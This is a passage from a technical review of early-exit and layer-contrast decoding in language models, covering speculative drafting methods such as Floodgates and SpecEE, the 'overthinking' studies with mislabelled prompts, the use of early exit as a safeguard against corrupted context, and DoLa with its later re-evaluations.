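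For Llama 3 70B, this search at first took 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for a check. Running parts of the search in parallel cut this to 0.14 seconds. Neighbouring tokens tend to need similar layers, so the system can also run the search just once in many cycles. In the end, the search added 4.8% to the total delay.

The method works best on large models. With greedy decoding, the average speedup over six tasks was 1.24 on Llama 3 8B and 1.67 on Llama 3 70B. On Llama 3.1 405B, it was between 1.73 and 1.82 on three of the tasks. With sampling, the average fell to 1.08 on the 8B model and 1.50 on the 70B model. For the 70B model, skipping 44 of 80 layers worked best on conversations. On GSM8K, that model produced 6.8 tokens per cycle but ran only 1.75 times as fast, because each guess still used almost half the layers. But the method doesn't change the weights, so the full model keeps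 its original accuracy.

### SpecEE does not check its exits

*SpecEE* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a draft model to help decide when the main model can stop. The draft model proposes four candidates for the next token. As the main model runs, a small network tracks the candidates' scores and predicts whether the answer has settled. When the network predicts that it has, the system scores the whole vocabulary and exits if the top-ranked token is one of the four.

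The later layers never check this token, so SpecEE can change the output. With SpecEE, Llama 2 7B used about 23 of its 32 layers on average and lost less than one percentage point on each of four accuracy tests. Its perplexity rose from 6.49 to 8.44 on one set of conversations and fell from 6.86 to 6.32 on a set of instructions.

The reported speedup of 2.25 is for SpecEE and EAGLE combined, relative to a basic program that uses neither. Nearly all the gain came from EAGLE, a draft-and-verify method with a small trained drafter. Adding SpecEE made it only 1.05 times as fast as EAGLE alone. SpecEE may add little because checking a sequence of guesses can stop only when every token in it has settled. Without EAGLE, SpecEE was 1.27 times as fast as the basic program on an A100 chip, and 1.12 times as fast as vLLM, a widely used serving engine.

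### Floodgates

A looped model can draft tokens with fewer loops and check them with all of its loops. LoopSpec does this without any training, taking its guess from an early loop. According to *LoopFill* (2026), LoopSpec starts on the next token before the check finishes. *LoopAhead* (2026) points out that each early reading predicts only one token, so drafting further ahead takes more loops.

*Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) introduces Floodgates, a method that drafts a block of tokens in one loop. It adds placeholders after the latest token and trains the model to fill them all in at once. The training adds small adapters to the weights, but they are active only during drafting, so the full model that checks the guesses stays the same.

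The placeholders can attend to the last loop's keys and values for earlier tokens, which previous checks have already computed. On Ouro 1.4B, this made generation 11% to 22% faster than drafting with the first loop's keys and values. It works on this model only after training. Without training, switching to the last loop's keys and values lowered the first loop's agreement with the full model from 88% to 33%.

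Ouro has four loops, so one loop takes about a quarter of a full pass. Since this one loop drafts every token in the block, a cycle takes about 1.25 passes regardless of the number of guesses. On GSM8K, Ouro 1.4B produced 7.6 tokens per cycle in one comparison, for a theoretical speedup of 6.1 and a measured one of 5.48. Suleymanzade and colleagues also trained separate drafters for this model on the same data:

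| Drafter | Trained weights | Tokens per cycle | Speedup on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one layer | 56 million | 2.9 | 2.55× |
| Separate, four layers | 210 million | 4.5 | 3.70× |
| DFlash, which drafts in blocks | 278 million | 5.1 | 4.32× |
| Floodgates | 61 million | 7.6 | 5.48× |

The much-quoted speedup of 7.5 is an average over benchmarks for Recurrent TinyLlama, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. This model normally runs its middle layers 32 times per token, so the baseline is slow. For this model, Floodgates also refines its first draft with 24 more passes. On GSM8K, the speedup for the similar Recurrent Llama 3.2 was between 3.4 and 4.4 with 4 to 16 loops, 5.2 with 32 loops and 7.4 with 64. Someone who can get good answers with fewer loops would therefore gain less than the largest figures suggest. With sampling, speedups were smaller, and LoopSpec was faster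 than Floodgates in 8 of 24 comparisons.

The same study tested block drafting with the early layers of an ordinary 16-layer model, Llama 3.2 1B. When the first four layers drafted, the speedup was 2.5 to 3.0 on the original model and 3.5 to 4.0 on a LayerSkip version. Training layers to predict the next token therefore also helps them draft several tokens at once.

### What serving software uses

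In August 2026, vLLM (2026) published tests of five kinds of drafter on nine models, using AMD chips. The change in output speed depended on the drafter, the number of guesses, the main model and the task, so no method was best in every case.

None of the five drafts with the main model's own early layers, but some do use intermediate hidden states:

- Native multi-token prediction is a module built into the main model. It takes a hidden state from that model and the current token, then drafts one token after another.
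- Gemma 4 has a separate drafter that uses the main model's hidden states and shares its KV cache.
- EAGLE-3 is a separate network trained for one main model. It takes hidden states from several of that model's layers and drafts one token at a time.
- DFlash also uses the main model's hidden states but drafts a block of tokens at once.
- DSpark adds a correction for dependence between the drafted tokens, and keeps only the first part of a draft if its confidence in the rest is low.

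These networks take hidden states as input rather than decoding them with a lens. The full model already computed these states when it processed earlier tokens, so no extra layers have to be run to get them. LayerSkip, by contrast, has to run its early layers for every new guess.

vLLM's *EAGLE3 Speculative Decoding on AMD Instinct GPUs* (2026) recommends EAGLE-3 for its high acceptance rate and consistent speedups. But in *Up to 3.55x Faster*, a vLLM contributor reports that an ordinary small draft model did better on a code-editing task, with a speedup of up to 3.55 and no special training. Direct comparisons with LayerSkip are scarce. Xu and colleagues' figures imply that EAGLE made Llama 2 7B about 2.1 times as fast, compared with 1.54 to 1.86 for LayerSkip, but the tasks and chips differed.

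### Why large batches gain less

Draft-and-verify decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, and larger batches leave less of it idle. On the TPU v5e, ordinary generation becomes limited by arithmetic at a batch of about 240 requests. With four guesses, each check processes five positions per request, so the chip reaches that limit at about 48 requests.

Beyond that point, every rejected guess takes time from other requests. With a = 0.8, the full model processes five positions to produce 3.36 tokens, which is 1.49 times the normal arithmetic per token. If the check can't reuse the work of a quarter-depth drafter, the factor rises to 1.79. When arithmetic alone sets the speed, generation would run at 67% of its normal rate in the first case and 56% in the second.

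vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* documentation accordingly lists smaller expected gains under heavy load for most drafters. Gains need not disappear, however. daily.dev, summarising tests published by Red Hat, reports that EAGLE-3 raised the output of gpt-oss-120B by 10% to 21% even with up to 200 simultaneous requests. Two or three guesses worked best. Long texts may help too, because each check reads a request's cache once for several tokens.

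Floodgates adjusts the number of guesses it checks to the load. It estimates the chance that a guess will survive by multiplying the drafter's probabilities up to that point. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the chances are 0.9, 0.72 and 0.36, so it drops the third guess first. It then checks however many guesses should produce the most tokens per second over the whole batch. At the largest batch size, this produced 19% more tokens per second on Ouro 1.4B and 54% more on Recurrent Llama 3.2 than checking every guess. With as many requests as fitted in an A100's memory, Floodgates still produced 2.1 times as many tokens per second as ordinary decoding on Ouro 1.4B and 2.7 times as many on Ouro 2.6B. On Recurrent Llama 3.2 with 128 requests, its speedup was 1.65, slightly below the 1.75 of DAS, a method that needs no training.

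## Can an earlier layer give a better answer than the last one?

Draft-and-verify decoding checks every guess against the last layer's output, but an earlier layer can be right where the last one is wrong. In ALBERT, for example, the patience rule scored higher on average than running every layer. Researchers use the term "overthinking" for cases where later layers turn a right answer into a wrong one.

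### Prompts with wrong labels

One way to give a language model a task is to put solved examples in the prompt. After "onions: plant/vegetable" and "hockey: sport", the correct completion of "horse:" is "animal". In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied the effect of wrong labels by swapping the labels consistently within each prompt, so that every vegetable might be labelled "sport". They ran 11 models on 14 text classification datasets and used the logit lens to read each layer's answer.

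With 40 wrongly labelled examples, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J was 28 points less accurate than with 40 correctly labelled ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the swapped label about twice as often as without examples, so it was copying the pattern rather than guessing at random.

In the lower layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong labels. The two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. Above that point, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with wrong ones. These are the averages over the 14 datasets for three models:

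| Model | Exit layer | Wrong labels, full → early | Correct labels, full → early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% → 47.7% | 65.5% → 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% → 44.6% | 54.2% → 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 32 of 44 | 45.2% → 46.1% | 61.7% → 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clearly larger than chance variation. The accuracies include a correction for models that favour one label. On a two-way task, an answer counts as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. A system that answers a single question would need other prompts to estimate that median. Without the correction, GPT-J's early layers were much noisier, but stopping early still helped on most datasets.

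The early layers' advantage also depended on the meaning of the labels. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" for a set of film reviews, GPT-J's early layers did no better than chance. The early layers therefore seem to get their right answers from the usual meaning of the label words, before later layers apply the pattern in the prompt. An early exit would give a better answer if the user mislabelled the examples by accident, but a wrong one if the user wants the model to follow the pattern, for example when using "sport" as a code word for vegetables.

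### The heads that copy labels

An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. When Halawi and colleagues switched off all of GPT-J's heads after layer 16, accuracy with wrong labels rose to 47.6%, almost the same as with an early exit. Switching off only the feedforward networks in those layers left it at 38.0%.

They then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. If a prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", such a head attends to those three labels when the model reaches "beet". On average, the five heads that attended most strongly to such labels raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. Random sets of five heads favoured neither label.

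Removing these five heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.3 points. Halawi and colleagues had chosen the heads on a separate toy task, so this result can't come from picking whichever heads worked best on the 14 datasets. Most of the gap remained, so other parts of the model must contribute to it.

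Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, three models on which the logit lens works poorly. When the examples in the prompt had wrong labels, accuracy on SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance at the last layer. SICK has three possible answers, so chance is about 0.33 and the peak is only 7 to 12 percentage points above it.

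A lens trained to match the model's final output can still give better answers than the model. Its translators were trained on ordinary text, which seldom contains long runs of mislabelled examples, so they probably approximate what the later layers usually do and leave out the copying that these prompts cause.

### A limit on the harm from bad context

False documents cause similar errors. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave six models trivia questions and a document in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell to 35.8%, from 70.8% with no document and 88.8% with the original.

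*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* combines early exit with a second safeguard. If no layer's highest probability passes the exit threshold, the system discards the examples or document and answers the bare question at full depth. The loss compares the result with that full-depth answer to the bare question:

loss = error with context − error without context.

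The loss is 1 if the context turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it corrected a wrong answer and 0 if it made no difference. A calibration procedure like CALM's then sets a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the average loss below a limit ε.

CALM's procedure requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work counted negative losses as zero, whereas the new method rescales all losses with (loss + 1)/2 and the limit with (ε + 1)/2. Suppose that, of 100 answers, the context turns 10 from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The average loss is −0.02, but it would be 0.10 if the corrections counted as zero. With a limit of 0.05 and enough calibration prompts, the threshold passes under the new method but fails under the old one.

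This makes the system less cautious but also weakens the protection. As with CALM, the guarantee covers only the average over a mix of prompts like the one used for calibration. Answers corrected on good prompts can offset answers made worse on bad ones, so a user with a misleading document has no guarantee.

The experiments covered eight classification tasks and SQuAD v2.0, a set of questions about given passages. The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, their LayerSkip versions and a T5 trained for early exit. The average loss stayed within the limit in every case. On the classification tasks with a limit of 0.05, the new method ran 53% fewer layers than the version that ignores negative losses. The saving relative to the full model must be smaller, because the system forbids exits in the first half of the layers, where models often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

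On SQuAD, the system discarded the passage for 3.0% of misleading questions and 0.9% of answerable ones. When it did so for a misleading question, the answer without the passage was better 71% of the time. The fallback usually helped in these cases, but the system rarely used it.

### Lost letter counts

Researchers have also found right answers in the middle layers when the prompt was not misleading. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models were right only about a third of the time, which is what random guessing would achieve. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1.

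A linear classifier trained on the hidden states at the word's last token nevertheless recovered the right count more than 80% of the time at most layers. Its test words were not in its training set, so it had not memorised them. The classifier worked whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers suppress the right answer. To find where this happens, they used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's final answer and the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and its feedforward network by about 8.

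This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the average includes only prompts that the model got wrong. For these prompts, the gap must be positive in the last layer, and it is small in early layers if both tokens still have low probabilities. The gap can therefore grow even if the correct count never ranked first. A patching experiment gives some causal support. When the experimenters copied the activity of one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B from a run on the original prompt into a run on an altered one, the output moved away from the correct count.

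Even if the last layers suppress the count, an early exit might not produce it. The classifier learned from correct answers, whereas an exit head has to produce a token using the unembedding. The count was also harder to recover at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Accuracy there stayed below 80% at every layer in Qwen2.5-3B.

### Subtracting an early layer

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", starts from the opposite assumption, that early layers are less reliable about facts than later ones. It favours tokens whose probability has grown between an early layer and the last. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, give each token v the score

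score(v) = log p(v) − log q(v),

where p is the full-depth distribution and q is the logit lens reading at an early layer. Softmax then turns the scores into new probabilities. For each token, the method picks the early layer whose reading differs most from the last one by Jensen–Shannon divergence. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's full-depth probability.

Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has three tokens:

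| Token | Early layer | Last layer | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.79 | 0.50 | −0.46 | 0.22 |
| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Vienna | 0.01 | 0.04 | excluded | 0 |

Normal greedy decoding would output "Sydney", but DoLa outputs "Canberra" because its probability more than doubled. Without the cut-off at 0.05, DoLa would output "Vienna", because its probability quadrupled.

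The subtraction favors tokens whose probability grows between the earlier layer and the last one, whether or not they are correct. If "Canberra" had gone from 0.70 to 0.60 and "Sydney" from 0.20 to 0.36, DoLa would have changed a right answer into a wrong one. On Halawi and colleagues' prompts, the later layers raise the probability of the wrong label, so DoLa would probably raise it further.

DoLa runs every layer and computes extra readings, so it saves no computation. It made generation 1% to 8% slower.

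Chuang and colleagues tested it mainly on the first LLaMA models, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A second language model judged whether each written answer was truthful and whether it was informative:

| Model | Truthful, normal → DoLa | Informative, normal → DoLa | Combined score, normal → DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% | 26.9% → 40.8% |
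| LLaMA-13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 93.6% → 94.9% | 32.4% → 44.6% |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 84.5% → 94.7% | 34.8% → 49.2% |

"I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. LLaMA-33B gave this answer 38.1% of the time with normal decoding and 8.2% with DoLa. DoLa greatly raised the model's combined score because the model answered more often, but the share of truthful answers fell.

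The gains were smaller on other tasks. Accuracy on FACTOR, which asks a model to choose the true continuation of a passage, rose by up to 4 points. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 1 to 3 points in the three larger models and fell slightly in the smallest. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on FACTOR's news passages fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

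The results also cast doubt on the idea that DoLa works by bringing out facts added by particular layers. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B chose the right answer 25.6% of the time with normal decoding and 32.2% with DoLa. Subtracting only the prediction decoded from the input embedding, before any layer has run, gave 31.6%, so nearly all of this gain was possible without finding the right middle layer.

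### Later tests of DoLa

Another multiple-choice measure, the share of probability that goes to true answers, rose much more in LLaMA-7B, from 40.6% to 63.8%. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax for this test because the scores were better without it. With the softmax, the figure rose only to 52.2%, half the gain.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) object that scores without the softmax are not log-probabilities, so adding them up over an answer's tokens can favour some answers because of their length. Suppose the early layer gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability. Every token's score is then its log-probability plus log 32,000, or about 10.4, which adds twice as much to the total for a ten-token answer as for a five-token one.

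Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa with the softmax on ten models. They searched for the best range of layers and cut-off for each model, which should have favoured the method. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 26% to 32% in the first Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. It did not change in five models and fell in three, including a drop from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. On FACTOR's news passages, only the first Llama gained more than one point.

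They also found that, in the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low through the early layers and then began to rise at the same layer. An early reading therefore does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A newer paper, *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026), followed the original evaluation and found gains outside the Llama family. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.1%, whereas Da Silva and colleagues had found that it stayed at 32%. Leaving out the softmax hardly affected this measure in LLaMA-7B, so that omission probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

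Sakai and colleagues also tried choosing the early layer by how widely its attention is spread over the text. One rule picks the layer with the widest spread, and another picks the layer with the narrowest. In five of six models, the two rules came within 0.6 points of each other on the share of probability given to true answers. For those models, it evidently mattered little which layer was used within the range the researchers had selected.

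### Finding the layer without the answer

Picking the best layer after seeing the scores makes early layers look better than they are. Suppose a model has 32 equally accurate layers, and the measured accuracy of each has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best-scoring layer would beat the last one by about three points on average, purely by chance. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

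Luck in choosing the best layer could explain the gains of GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, but GPT-J's ten-point gain is too large for that. Halawi and colleagues also quote different exit layers for the same model in different comparisons, such as 30 and 36 for GPT2-XL. On Llama 2 7B, stopping after layer 19 beat the full model on all 16 datasets in one comparison, which luck can hardly explain. For Pythia 6.9B, the quoted exit is layer 5, which beat the full model on 11 of 16. If the two were equally good, layer 5 would still win on at least 11 datasets about one time in ten, and there were 32 layers to choose from.

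A fair test uses one set of prompts to choose the layer and another to measure its accuracy. In one such test of DoLa on LLaMA-7B, the best fixed layer to subtract was layer 10 on one sample of mathematics problems and layer 2 on another. Using layer 10 on the second sample lowered accuracy.

Choosing a layer separately for each question, as in Glavas and colleagues' oracle test, inflates the benefit even more. If three layers gave independent random answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one would be right 87.5% of the time. Most of the evidence for overthinking comes from questions with a few fixed answers, where an uninformative reading is often right by chance. This is much less likely in open-ended text, where an early layer has to produce the right token out of tens of thousands.

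A working system also needs a rule for choosing a layer without knowing the correct answer. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the logit lens readings of all layers whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly. The classifiers were right 73% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 74% for always predicting the more common outcome. They are useful for flagging doubtful answers, but they don't identify a layer with a better answer.

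Detecting a bad prompt may be easier. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B normal prompts and prompts with an added instruction to print a wrong answer, and used the tuned lens to record how the probabilities of the possible answers changed across layers. A detector fitted to these records from normal prompts alone separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector using hidden states from the middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine, and it doesn't need the upper layers.

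Once a system has flagged a prompt, it can stop at an earlier layer or answer again without the suspicious text. In a preliminary test by Halawi and colleagues, GPT-NeoX did better on such prompts when it stopped at layer 20 than when it ran all its layers. Stopping early was only sometimes better than answering without any examples.
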